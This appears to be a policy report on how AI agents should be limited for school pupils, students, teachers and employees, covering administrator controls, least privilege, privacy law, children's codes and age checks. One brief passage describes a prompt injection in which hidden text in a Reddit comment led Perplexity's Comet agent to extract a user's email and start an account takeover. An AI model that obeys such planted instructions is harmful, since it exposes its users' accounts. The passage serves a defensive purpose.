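University students are adults, but their coursework has the same purpose as a pupil's. If the setting depends on the purpose of the work, agents should also be off by default on university course platforms. A student's agent could still pay the rent, because that task isn't assigned for learning.

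McMaster stops short of a ban. It accepts in its guidance that no one can reliably monitor every use of AI and that students "ultimately make choices" about their learning. It recommends discussing those choices candidly and separating practice from evaluation in assessments. That separation also matters for permissions. A student who hands a practice quiz to an agent mainly harms their own preparation, which an adult may be entitled to do. But other people rely on exam marks, so the university has a reason to block agents during exams whatever the student's age.

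The purpose argument therefore supports having agents off by default for all learners, but it doesn't settle whether learners may switch them on. To justify denying a 13-year-old that choice for a practice quiz, a school also needs an argument about children's judgement or its own responsibility for them.

#### Apprentices and junior employees

At work, a single task can both produce something the company needs and teach the employee who does it. Suppose a company asks a new employee to write the monthly report so that she learns where its money goes. The company needs the report, but it also needs someone who will understand next year's reports.

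The short-term case for AI may be strongest for trainees. Fournier and Łodzikowski cite a large study of customer support staff in which an AI assistant increased issues resolved per hour by about 15% on average, and by around 30% for less experienced workers. The study tested an assistant, not an agent, and measured output. An employer who considered only output would switch the tool on for trainees first.

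The purpose argument implies that the new employee's agent should be off for the report and on for her timesheet. A company-wide default can't make that distinction, because it depends on why her manager gave her each task. Training can also be a reason to allow AI. New York lets high-school pupils on vocational courses use AI tools under supervision, because they may need the tools to learn the job.

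#### Pupils with disabilities

A pupil who cannot use a mouse or keyboard might have an agent open the learning platform, find the history essay question, type what the pupil dictates and submit the essay. The teacher did not set the essay to teach those steps, and the pupil still composes it. If the agent also chose the evidence and wrote the argument, the pupil would lose the same practice as any other pupil.

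New York's policy exempts assistive technology in a pupil's Individualized Education Program or 504 plan, the two formal plans American schools use to set out support for pupils with disabilities. Utah makes a similar exception to its grade-by-grade limits on classroom technology. In New York, the team responsible for the plan decides what the pupil needs, so it would be the natural group to specify which steps an agent may take.

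New York also promises English learners continued access to the tools they need. Whether translation should be allowed can depend on the lesson. Translating the question helps a pupil start a history essay, but in an English lesson, translating may be the exercise itself.

#### Lessons about agents

In a lesson on how to use agents, pupils have to operate one, so a default of "off" would defeat the purpose. Utah's law allows high schools to offer "AI sandbox" courses, in which pupils experiment under supervision in a controlled digital environment. Its rule on academic work also lets a teacher authorise AI for a specific instructional purpose. For an agent, that would mean staying off until a teacher turns it on for a particular lesson, then going off again afterwards. A ban on a whole grade, like New York's, doesn't give a middle-school teacher that option.

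### Leaving school unprepared

Opponents argue that pupils will encounter agents at work and at home whatever the school does, and will be worse at using them if they haven't practised at school. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs Digital Promise, a nonprofit concerned with technology and equity, told Klein that children of middle- and upper-income parents will learn to use AI at home and that "the poor kids in New York City will be the ones who will suffer".

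The reply is that learning to use an agent is different from having it do the homework, and a school can teach the first while blocking the second. A pupil who hands over a history essay practises little beyond typing "finish everything due by Friday". To supervise the agent well, the pupil would need to know enough history to notice when the essay is wrong. Pupils should therefore learn the subject first, and New York says its literacy classes should help pupils think critically about AI "before they begin to rely on it".

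This answers the objection in principle, but New York's provision is limited. High-school pupils get two 45-minute classes a year. The pilots can reach at most about one in six of the city's older pupils. The city's descriptions of the pilots mention coaching, guided practice and class projects, but not giving an agent a task and checking what it did. Los Angeles pupils cannot use generative AI on district devices this year. Julie Samuels, who runs the technology industry group Tech:NYC and sits on New York's advisory panel, welcomed the tools for career preparation but wanted pupils to have access for more than an hour a week.

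Brizard's point about inequality partly holds. If children learn by doing the work, a richer child whose agent writes the essays at home loses something too, and poorer children don't need to lose it as well. But the richer child may also have a parent who shows them how to check an agent's work. For children without such a parent, school may be the only place to learn this, so lessons on agents are a necessary part of this view.

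### What this means for work due by Friday

On school laptops, the agent is off by default for quizzes, videos, essays and class discussions. Blocking only submission would still let the agent draft essays. A teacher can turn the agent on for a lesson about agents, and a pupil's disability plan can allow it to help with particular steps.

The employee's agent is on by default for all four tasks (the report, the client quote, the timesheet and the supplier's invoice) because the company wants them finished. The exception is work that a manager has given a trainee for practice. Whether the quote and the invoice should wait for someone's approval depends on the risk involved, which other rules cover.

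At home, the adult's agent should also be on by default, because the purpose of paying an electricity bill is to get it paid, not to practise paying bills. The same is true of the consent form, the present and the bicycle. The risk that the agent sends a stranger to someone's address would need a separate safeguard. If the adult is taking an evening course, the agent should be off by default for the exercises.

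A history essay is still schoolwork when a 13-year-old opens it on a personal account at home, so on this view the agent should be off for it there too, but the school doesn't control that account. In ChatGPT for Teens, the agent's browser is on by default and Study Mode is off by default, roughly the reverse of what this view recommends for homework.

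## The view that the organisation's administrator should decide

On this view, the school or company should set the limits on agents through its administrator, because it owns the accounts and knows what each task is for. Without knowing that, Google and OpenAI can't reliably turn agents off for practice and on for paperwork. They can't tell whether a manager assigned the monthly report to train a new employee, or whether Friday's maths quiz counts towards a grade. The school or company is also often responsible for the damage when an agent gets something wrong.

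The view doesn't favour any particular setting. The Los Angeles administrators who blocked generative AI in September used the power it would give them. Education Week reports that Plymouth, an Ohio district, keeps Gemini off because its teachers "as a whole haven't been trained to use it", a fact Google could not have known. Another district could use the same power to allow an agent. Ward (2026), in *How one district is setting guardrails around AI innovation*, quotes a district leader who sees the real choice as "guided or ungoverned AI". CoSN, the American association of school technology leaders, argues in *From Risk to Readiness* that opting out doesn't stop pupils from using AI and only removes adult guidance and the school's safeguards.

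Those leaders mostly want to keep the decision. In a survey with 607 responses for CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a majority wanted advice from their state on every AI topic, but no more than 18% wanted formal requirements on any of them.

### How organisations control accounts and devices

Companies and schools manage computers in much the same way. The organisation issues each person an account and enrols each laptop with a management service. The laptop then downloads the organisation's policies and applies them to whoever signs in. The administrator sets those policies in a web console, which arranges accounts and devices in a tree of organisational units. A district might have one branch for staff and one for pupils, with a unit for each school or year group below. Units inherit settings from those above them, so the administrator can turn agents off for everyone with one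 change at the top, then turn them back on for staff with a second.

An administrator can control apps and websites with a block list, which lets users open anything not on it, or an allow list, which lets them open only what is on it. The choice matters most for new products. Under a block list, a newly released agent works on every laptop until someone notices and blocks it, while under an allow list users can't open it until it is approved.

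Roles save the administrator from setting permissions person by person. A payroll clerk gets the payroll role, which gives her access to the salary files, and loses that access when she moves to sales. Logs record who signed in, what they opened and what they changed, so the organisation can work out how a mistake happened.

Providers have extended these tools to agents. *New ways to navigate the AI era with Google's enterprise platforms* (Still and Berschadski, 2026) announced in April that employers in the United States could turn on auto browse by policy for eligible users. It also described tools for blocking unapproved AI services and remotely removing risky browser extensions. In May, however, Google's help page still described auto browse as unavailable to managed accounts.

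Microsoft lets an administrator allow agents according to who made them (Microsoft, the organisation itself or an outside company), and choose who may use them and who may share them with colleagues. The administrator can also apply a template of policies to each new agent. Microsoft sets a small minimum by locking its own policies in the template, so the administrator can add to them but not remove them.

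The other controls do little until somebody uses them. According to Microsoft's *Configure Agent 365 Access and Sharing Policies*, an organisation that skips the settings page allows every type of agent, for every user, with unrestricted sharing. Microsoft compares this to "leaving the front door open", although it chose these defaults itself.

### Least privilege

When administrators decide what to allow, the usual standard is least privilege. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle in 1975, when many people shared one large computer. They wanted every program and user to have only the privileges needed for the job, so that an accident or error would do less damage.

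The principle of giving people and programs only the access they need took decades to become normal. Personal computers long let ordinary users run with full administrator rights, so any program they opened could change the whole machine. Microsoft moved Windows away from this in 2007 with Vista, which required the user's approval before a program could use those rights. Large organisations adopted the principle partly through rules and audits. US federal standards include it among the controls for government systems, and the payment card industry requires businesses to restrict card data to staff whose jobs need it.

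Agents make least privilege harder to apply because they often work under the user's sign-in. An employee who needs sales figures for a monthly report may also have access to personnel files that someone shared with her years ago. She has never opened them, but an agent that searches everything she can access might. Under least privilege, the agent would have its own identity, with access to the sales folder and permission to write drafts, but no power to approve invoices.

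But somebody has to know in advance what access the task needs, and that isn't clear from an instruction like "finish everything due by Friday". If the administrator guesses too narrowly, the agent stops halfway and the employee asks for wider access, and granting enough of these exceptions will make the rule ineffective.

### Treating models as insiders

In computer security, an insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who can do harm without having to break in. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied this idea to AI in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026). He writes that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular piece of code, but nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or to particular numbers inside it. Companies are nevertheless giving models sensitive data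 and the power to act. Even a model that isn't malicious might, like a trusted employee, make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control, and Nadella argues that the organisation should plan for both.

Nadella's main proposal is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A company can buy a model from a provider, but the company should decide what the model can access and do, and it remains responsible despite the provider's assurances. The controls must be outside the model, a requirement Nadella traces to a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Models can help test one another, but a company that relies on one model to watch another may end up with "nested black boxes".

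The essay sets out seven rules. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the rule that an authorised person can always pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. Other rules require that every meaningful action leave a tamper-proof record, that no model verify its own work, and that people affected by a failure hear about it promptly.

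Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, adds that a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account, because ability and authority are separate questions. Neely writes that most companies answer both questions for AI "with a single click".

Microsoft sells both agents and the console for restricting them, so Nadella has a commercial reason to recommend more management. His argument still applies to an employee's agent, whose mistakes may look much like a careless colleague's. It applies less well to a pupil's agent, because an agent that writes a pupil's history essay hasn't made a mistake and no attacker controls it.

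### What schools check before they approve a tool

Schools are supposed to vet a product before pupils or teachers use it. In CoSN's survey, 86% of districts had a process for approving free tools. About two-thirds required a review by IT staff, and 61% kept a list of approved apps. Only 56% required vendors to provide safety information about their products.

The district then signs a data agreement with the company, covering what pupil data the company receives, how it may use the data and when it must delete it. F3 Law's *Legal Considerations for AI in Education* (2026) advises districts to ask for notice of any new terms that could bring in AI, because the AI may go beyond what the district agreed to. This advice is especially useful for agents, because a company can add one to a browser after the district has approved it.

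In the United States, these agreements must satisfy the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a 1974 law on student records. Venzke explained in written testimony to Congress that a school generally needs a parent's consent before it discloses personal information from a pupil's education records. There are 16 exceptions, and educational software usually relies on the one for "school officials", which covers teachers, paid staff and volunteers, and can extend to outside companies.

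A company qualifies only if it does a job that the school would otherwise give to its own employees. It must also meet the criteria in the school's annual notice to families, stay under the school's direct control in how it uses and keeps the records, and use them only for the authorised purpose. The ACLU (2025) points out that the exceptions allow disclosure but do not require it, so a district can turn down an agent that would qualify.

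An agent that drafts attendance letters under a contract with the district could plausibly meet these conditions, because office staff would otherwise write the letters. A teacher's personal browser agent probably couldn't, because the district has no contract with the agent's provider and no control over the records it reads. CIT Solutions' *AI Agents in Schools*, a vendor's blog post, recommends that districts negotiate their own data agreements, refuse standard consumer terms, and give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs.

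FERPA does much less about a pupil's own agent, because it binds the school and not, for example, a 13-year-old who lets an agent read classmates' posts. Clarke (2026) argues that the school official exception protects pupils poorly even where it applies, because Congress wrote the law long before software could collect eight-year-olds' typing patterns.

### What the guidance says about agents

State guidance often leaves the decision to districts. By the end of 2025, 34 states had issued guidance, according to NASBE, the national association of state boards of education. California's is optional, although the California Department of Education notes on its *Artificial Intelligence* page that districts must still follow federal and state law. The Illinois State Board of Education asks for "locally determined purpose and use" in its *Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2026). The US Department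 of Education's August guidance on classroom technology is also non-binding. According to Ellerson Ng (2026), in *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools*, it suggests that schools first ask what learning problem a product solves.

EdTech's *Writing and Updating K–12 AI Use Policies That Meet the Moment* (2026) reports that many schools' policies haven't kept up with agents. *AI In Education* (2026), a February draft from Utah's state board of education (USBE), does define agentic AI. Under "Prohibited Use", it says teachers and students need to understand how such systems work and how to use them "with a human in the loop", which is closer to a training goal than a rule an administrator could enforce.

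The State of Oklahoma's *Guidance and Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence in Oklahoma K-12 Schools* (2026) explains a new state law that bars AI from being the primary basis for grades, discipline or placement. Before adopting any AI tool, a district must verify that it can configure the tool to prevent it from issuing a grade or punishment on its own. The state also suggests asking vendors whether the tool keeps an unalterable log that distinguishes what the AI produced from what a person confirmed.

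Oklahoma's educators must initiate, supervise and review any AI interaction that affects a pupil's learning, assessment or records. If a pupil tells an agent to finish everything due by Friday, no educator has initiated the interaction, so a district that left such an agent on would probably break this rule. Arkansas requires districts to define authorised uses of AI and leave final decisions to an authorised employee, according to the Education Commission of the States' *State Artificial Intelligence AI Guidelines* (2026).

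Some school districts, such as PCCS in the United States, bar staff and pupils from using AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet for school business. PCCS manages Chrome and has a data agreement with Google, but it does not manage the newer browsers or have data agreements with their makers. It also warns that hidden instructions on a web page can hijack the browser's agent.

Corporate IT staff have also considered blocking AI browsers, for the same reason. IT Brew's *With AI browsers, IT pros consider a severe strategy* (2025) describes how researchers showed that hidden text in a Reddit comment could make Perplexity's Comet browser extract a user's email address and begin an account takeover. Perplexity worked with the researchers on a fix, but one interviewee recommended blocking AI browsers until IT teams had "a better handle" on using them safely.

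### The teacher's agent

Teachers are employees whose inboxes, gradebooks and shared drives are full of children's records. If a teacher tells an agent to finish everything due by Friday, it might mark 30 essays, email two families about missing work and prepare notes for a substitute. All of these tasks involve pupils' names, and some probably involve a pupil's health or behaviour.

Similar products already exist. GovTech's *AI Agents in Education* describes an agent from Instructure, the maker of Canvas, that follows requests such as "grant this student an extension". It changes the due date, sets up a reminder for the student and reminds the instructor to grade the work separately. OpenAI's *Understanding Workspace Agents in K-12 education* (Gulezian, 2026) suggests agents that draft messages to families or assemble a substitute's packet from seating notes and reminders about pupils' support.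 All its examples are for adults, and it advises giving agents only the tools, files and actions they need and having staff approve messages before families receive them. OpenAI's *Hello Education. Meet Agents*, written mainly for universities, calls this approach "controlled delegation".

Nate Ober of Amazon Web Services told GovTech that the margin of error compounds with each step of a task. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time. That rate may be good enough for a draft lesson plan, but not for 30 marks.

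Washington, DC's education office has written a model AI policy for school staff, which recommends that they use only approved enterprise tools (OSSE, 2026). The policy prohibits using AI to decide on discipline or eligibility for disability support. Staff may use AI with safeguards to review and grade pupils' work, and more freely for lesson plans and school communications as long as a person checks the result. In February, only 45% of the city's local education agencies had their own staff AI policy.

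Without a policy, teachers may pick an agent themselves. In the poll that Walker reports, more than half of teachers said their school had given them no guidance on AI. ClassCloud, a newsletter on AI in schools, points out that free accounts, such as Anthropic's year of Claude for verified educators, go directly to individual teachers without passing through the district. An administrator who wants to protect pupils' records therefore needs to offer teachers a good approved agent as well as block the others.

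### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

If an employee's AI agent sends a client the wrong price, the company may have to honour it. A business generally has to keep agreements that its employees make within their authority, or within the authority a client could reasonably assume they had. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal.

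For harm outside a contract, an employer usually pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. An AI agent isn't an employee or a legal person, so an injured outsider would normally blame the employee who used it, or the company's own carelessness in setting it up. The company is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

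Schools have a duty to take reasonable care of the pupils in their charge. A school could be liable if an agent it supplied put a child in contact with a stranger and the school should have foreseen this, although public schools in many US states have some immunity from such claims.

A pupil's purchases are different because the pupil isn't buying on the school's behalf. In most common-law countries, people under 18 can cancel most contracts, except those for necessities such as food. If a pupil's agent signs up for a paid subscription, the seller may be unable to enforce the contract. A provider's terms that make users responsible for everything their agents do may also be hard to enforce against a 13-year-old.

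This is a good reason to let administrators decide at work. The company loses money on the bad quote and can prevent the next one by changing a setting. At school, the administrator may not bear the largest loss. If agents write a year's history essays, pupils learn less history, but American courts have generally rejected claims that a school failed to teach. Families also can't sue under FERPA if an agent leaks a child's records, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the law gives individuals no right to sue. Schools have other reasons to care, including professional duty and angry parents. But because school administrators often don't bear the loss, the case for letting them decide has to rest mainly on what they know and control.

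### When the administrator and the user want different things

An administrator works for the organisation, which users may have good reason to distrust. A company that keeps logs to reconstruct an agent's mistakes can also use them to see how long an employee spent on a report. The Los Angeles school district can track pupils' AI use on their personal devices while they are signed in to a school account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026).

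The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* (2026) responds to that distrust with sample requests for information, demands to bargain and contract language. The union represents 117,000 educators and wants AI kept out of public education until people fully understand the risks. It wants to protect pupils, as well as teachers' jobs and their discretion over how they teach.

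Those who want the administrator to decide can reply that an employee's agent spends the company's money and speaks in its name, so someone must be able to refuse on the company's behalf. This is a convincing reason to let the administrator block an invoice, but it doesn't justify letting managers read everything the employee typed. A company can log what the agent did to company systems, restrict who sees other records and publish its rules. In some places employees also have a right to be consulted. Pupils can't bargain or easily leave, but Oklahoma gives their parents some power through an annual notice of the AI tools in use and a right to opt out without academic penalty.

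### Schools with few staff and little leverage

A large company can assign a team to its agents, but in CoSN's survey, 78% of the smallest school districts (fewer than 1,750 pupils) had the equivalent of one to three full-time IT staff for everything. Across all districts, 65% said they lacked the staff they needed for cybersecurity. A quarter of the technology leaders, who would be setting the limits on agents, had never heard the term "agentic AI", and only 36% could define or explain it.

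Districts also have little power over providers. Jiang (2026) explains in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* that even New York and Los Angeles haven't persuaded Google to offer Search without its AI features, and that every district that uses Google will soon have to decide what to do with the new switch.

Sharing the work of vetting AI tools would help. About a quarter of the leaders in CoSN's survey wanted their state to keep pupils safe with AI tools by curating a set of approved options. The Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy* gives districts a ready-made vetting process that requires independent evidence about a product before pupils use it. A small district could also copy Oklahoma's questions for vendors.

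A safer default would help more. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot is switched off by default on school pupils' accounts, according to Education Week, whereas Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that Google's Gemini rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission". A district with one technician can leave an agent off until somebody has time to vet it, but if the agent is on by default, the provider's choice stands until somebody has time to review it. Letting small districts decide therefore works only if agents are off by default, which only the provider or the law can arrange.

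### The Friday tasks under an administrator's rules

On the school laptop, the agent is off until the district has vetted it, signed a data agreement and added it to the allow list. The district then decides what the agent may do. One district might let it search the library catalogue but keep it out of the learning platform, which holds the quiz, the video, the essay and the discussion. Another might let it read the to-do list, if the software can allow reading without allowing submission. A third could let it write the essay where state law permits, though someone who thinks the purpose of an assignment is for students to do the work would reject that.

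The teacher's agent can use the records of the teacher's own classes to draft feedback and messages. The teacher enters the marks and sends the emails.

The employee uses the company's approved agent, which has its own identity and can open the sales figures but not the personnel files. It drafts the report and fills in the timesheet. The client quote needs her approval, or her manager's if it exceeds a certain price. The agent may never approve the supplier's invoice, because the company wants a named person to be accountable for each payment.

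At home there is no administrator, so what an agent may do about the electricity bill, the consent form, the present and the bicycle depends on the provider's settings and any changes the adult makes. The same goes for the history essay once the 13-year-old opens it on a personal account.

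## The view that age should fix a floor nobody can lower

A school's rules stop applying when a 13-year-old closes the school laptop and opens a history essay on a personal account. Advocates of children's rights argue that some protection should continue, because the child's judgement is the same in both settings. They want a floor, set by the user's age, that applies both at school and at home.

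They start from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989), which covers everyone under 18. Under the convention, a child's best interests must be a primary consideration in any action concerning the child, and adults must take account of children's "evolving capacities". The UK and every EU country have ratified it. The United States hasn't, so a floor for American pupils would need another basis in law.

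### Why a default might not be enough

A 13-year-old can see that an agent will save an evening's work, but will find it harder than most adults to judge what they will lose by skipping a year of essays, or who might end up with the classmates' posts that the agent has read. Friends make these judgments even harder. According to the *Children's code strategy progress update* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, children often share information because of social pressure and fear of missing out. A pupil whose friends all use agents might give an agent the essay to write for the same reasons.

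Pupils also can't choose their school's software, and the adults who are supposed to protect them can all miss the same thing. A district might have missed Google's notice about the Gemini tab, and the parents of one of its pupils might never have linked a ChatGPT account to turn off the agent's browser. The child could then have both products without anyone having decided that they should.

A more protective default would help that child only until somebody changed it. The child might change it, or a school might, to get Google Search back quickly.

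### The Children's Code in the UK

The best-known rules on default settings for children are in the ICO's *Age appropriate design*, usually called the Children's Code. It covers online services that children are likely to use. The ICO must take the code into account when it enforces data protection law, but departing from the code is illegal only if it also breaches the underlying legislation.

The ICO's *Default settings* explains the standard that default settings must be "high privacy" unless the provider can show a compelling reason for something else, taking account of the child's best interests. Other users can't see the child's data unless the child allows it. The provider may use only the data it needs to run the service, and the child has to switch on any optional use, including sharing with other companies. New features also start at high privacy. The ICO's reason is that many children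 never change the settings they are given.

If a provider added an agent to a browser that a teenager already used, the agent's optional uses of personal data would therefore be off by default. But it is hard to decide which uses are optional. A provider doesn't have to offer a setting for data that its core service needs, and the provider of a browser agent might argue that reading everything on the screen is its core service. The ICO warns that it will examine such claims very carefully.

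The code is also weaker than a floor in two ways. First, children can change most of the settings themselves, although the provider must not nudge them to and should give them the option of changing a setting for one session only. Second, the code concerns personal data, so it could limit an agent that reads the class roster but would do much less to limit one that writes a history essay from library books.

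Since 5 February 2026, UK law has required online services that children are likely to use to take account of "children's higher protection matters" when they design their protections, according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, a guide for businesses. A&O Shearman's *ICO updates guidance on using children's information* lists these matters as how best to protect and support children, that children may be less aware of risks and of their rights, and that their needs differ with age. The duty is binding, but a provider can "take account" of children's needs without choosing any particular setting. The ICO considers that a service following the Children's Code will probably meet the duty.

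The campaign group 5Rights thinks the code could already protect children from much of the harm AI does if the ICO enforced it. In *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms*, the group points out that the ICO has not confirmed any service as compliant with all 15 standards, and calls the ICO's enforcement "piecemeal".

### The EU's rules for online platforms

In the EU, Article 28(1) of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) set out what those measures might be. The Commission says that following them is voluntary and doesn't guarantee compliance, but it will use them to assess platforms.

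The Commission goes further than the Children's Code on defaults. It recommends that minors' accounts start at the highest level of privacy and safety, with location, microphone and camera off. It also asks platforms to consider making some of those settings impossible to change, either for all minors or for those of certain ages, and to remove some features from their accounts. A few protections come close to a floor, because the Commission wants them to apply whatever the minor chooses. For example, a stranger should never be able to find or contact a minor easily.

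Platforms should assess the risks of AI features before offering them to minors, and the features should not switch on automatically. Platforms also shouldn't encourage minors to use the features or let the features steer minors towards purchases. 5Rights' *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls the recommended defaults "excellent and comprehensive".

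However, these guidelines would leave out many agents. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. A social network fits this definition, but a browser agent that works inside a pupil's private accounts probably doesn't. Most small companies are also exempt.

### What regulators have written about agents

The ICO began to address agents directly in 2026. In a January report, it warned that agents might use more personal information than a task needs, and that organisations might define an agent's purpose too broadly to allow open-ended tasks. "Finish everything due by Friday" is one such open-ended task. The report's list of new risks does not single out children.

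The ICO's *Innovation opportunities*, part of the same report, describes an arrangement much like what advocates of a floor want. Suppliers would build in fundamental protections, organisations would add their own controls over data and permissions, and users would decide what else to share. But the ICO's *Next steps* says that no part of the report should be treated as guidance.

On 8 October the ICO followed with a 37-page call for evidence, open until 20 November, which covers security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and the lawful use of data. Nothing in it is binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO isn't suggesting that companies can wait for the code. "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance," Richard Nevinson said in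 a statement reported the same day (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

The ICO (2026) has promised separate guidance on agents during 2026/27, and A&O Shearman expects the statutory code to cover children's data. The ICO also plans to research how AI affects children (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK privacy regulator eyes bigger AI role with statutory code, sandbox*). It has not yet specified which actions an agent may take for a 13-year-old.

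### Advice for schools and governments

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product standards for England updated in January 2026, contains the most detailed advice on schoolwork. The department expects AI products for pupils not to give final answers or full solutions by default. The products should begin with hints, ask the pupil to try a step, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. They should also require extra effort or a teacher's approval before a pupil can switch to a mode that gives answers more freely.

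The department also wants products to detect when pupils let them do the thinking, such as when a pupil chooses "complete this for me", which is much like the 13-year-old's instruction. But the department wrote its standards for products that answer questions, and they don't cover agents that sign in to a learning platform and submit work. The standards do require that administrators be able to set different permission levels for different users.

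These standards are expectations, not law, although they refer to laws that bind suppliers and schools. A supplier can ignore the standards and risk only its sales to schools. They apply to products for educational settings, so they wouldn't cover the pupil's personal account at home. The education minister Olivia Bailey cited them when an MP asked whether schools and parents consent to AI features in products such as Google Workspace (Parallel Parliament, *Primary Education*, 2026). The ICO and the government are working towards a separate code on children's data in educational technology, which could give some of these expectations legal force.

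The third version of UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, published in 2025, advises governments and companies worldwide. Its ten requirements include safety, privacy, fairness and support for children's best interests, but they don't specify default settings. UNICEF also asks governments and companies to prepare children for developments in AI, and it sees AI as a way to make learning more accessible to children with disabilities. A floor that barred everyone under 18 from using any agent would conflict with both aims.

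Common Sense Media's complaint that Gemini treats an 11-year-old like a high school senior is also an argument from age. It supports different protections at different ages, not just one minimum for everyone under 18.

### Education and employment in the EU AI Act

Unlike the rules described so far, which separate children from adults, the EU's AI Act mostly classifies AI systems by use, and its high-risk categories for education and work apply whatever the person's age. In education, high-risk systems are those that decide who gets into a school or course, evaluate what people have learned, assess what level of education they should receive, or watch for cheating in tests. At work, they are those that select job applicants, influence promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate their performance.

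The reasons for the two categories are similar. These decisions can affect someone's education, career and ability to earn a living, and they can repeat old patterns of discrimination. A single provision of the Act also bans most AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools.

Employees usually can't choose the software they use at work any more than pupils can at school, which makes it harder to draw a sharp line between them. An agent that scores an employee's work also affects her much as a marking agent affects a pupil. If lack of control over software justifies a floor, many adults should have one too. The case for giving children extra protection has to rest on their less mature judgement and their dependence on adults.

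The high-risk categories wouldn't cover a pupil's agent that writes the history essay, because it doesn't evaluate anybody. They would probably cover a teacher's agent that marks 30 essays.

Providers and the organisations that use these systems also have longer to prepare than the Act first gave them. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to the education and employment categories, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and medical devices.

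### How a provider learns a user's age

A floor based on age protects only the children the provider recognises as children. The simplest way to identify them is to ask users their age, but a 12-year-old who wants an account can enter an earlier year of birth. Most errors therefore give children adult settings. The European Commission does not accept self-declared age as an appropriate check. John Edwards, the UK's Information Commissioner, has also called it inadequate, according to Mondaq's *ICO continues to show teeth when it comes to protecting children's data*. In February 2026 the ICO fined one online platform £14 million after finding, among other things, that it had no lawful basis for using the data of children under 13.

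School records are a much better way to establish age, because a school knows its pupils' dates of birth and the provider doesn't need to scan anyone's face or passport. Mistakes come from how the school labels accounts. As with Workspace Studio, a school can remove an age limit by labelling a 15-year-old as an adult, and a teacher it forgets to label as an adult may get a pupil's limits. The record also stays with the school account, so OpenAI can't use it to determine the same pupil's age on a personal account.

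Providers can instead estimate age. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system uses the general topics a person discusses, the time of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. OpenAI acknowledges that the system makes mistakes. It can treat an adult as a teenager or the reverse, and a family that shares one account gives it mixed signals. A provider that treats doubtful cases as children will mistake fewer children for adults, but more adults will have to prove their age.

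Even a low error rate affects many people. TechRepublic reports that Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts in Australia because it judged their owners to be under 16. If 2% of those decisions were wrong, Meta would have locked out 15,000 people who were old enough.

Checking an official document gives the most certainty about a date of birth, but does not always establish who is using the account. A child can borrow a parent's passport or use an account that a parent has already verified. Some people have no suitable document. Collecting documents also creates a risk that they will be leaked. In October 2025, Discord said that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to challenge a decision about their age.

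### What happens at 18

OpenAI has begun to move teenagers' accounts to adult settings automatically, a process it describes in *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. The user and any linked parent get about a week's notice. The teen protections then switch off, the link to the parent ends, and study hours and quiet hours no longer apply. The user can turn on a setting that reduces sensitive content, but it doesn't restore everything the teen version had.

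Some students turn 18 while they are still at school. An 18-year-old in the final year may be set the same history essay as a 17-year-old classmate, for the same purpose. A floor based on age can't account for this, but the school's own limits can.

A wrong estimate causes a more serious problem. If OpenAI's system concludes that a 16-year-old is 18, the teenager can correct it by verifying their age, but a parent can't do this for them. A 16-year-old who prefers the adult version can therefore lower the protection by ignoring the notice. Even a parent who notices the mistake has to persuade the teenager to fix it, and may then need a new invitation to be accepted before the parental controls work again.

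The settings that change with age also have little effect on what an agent may do. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* compares several features for adults and teenagers. Teenagers see no ads, get more cautious answers and have safe search on by default in OpenAI's Atlas browser. The comparison contains no separate rule for what an agent may buy, send or submit.

### Objections from privacy, maturity and parents

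Privacy critics point out that a provider can't identify children without also checking adults. Less accurate methods don't necessarily solve this problem, since the Commission acknowledges that they may use more personal data than accurate ones. Protecting children can also mean monitoring them. Under England's standards, products should record pupils' prompts and report how often pupils rely on the product to think for them.

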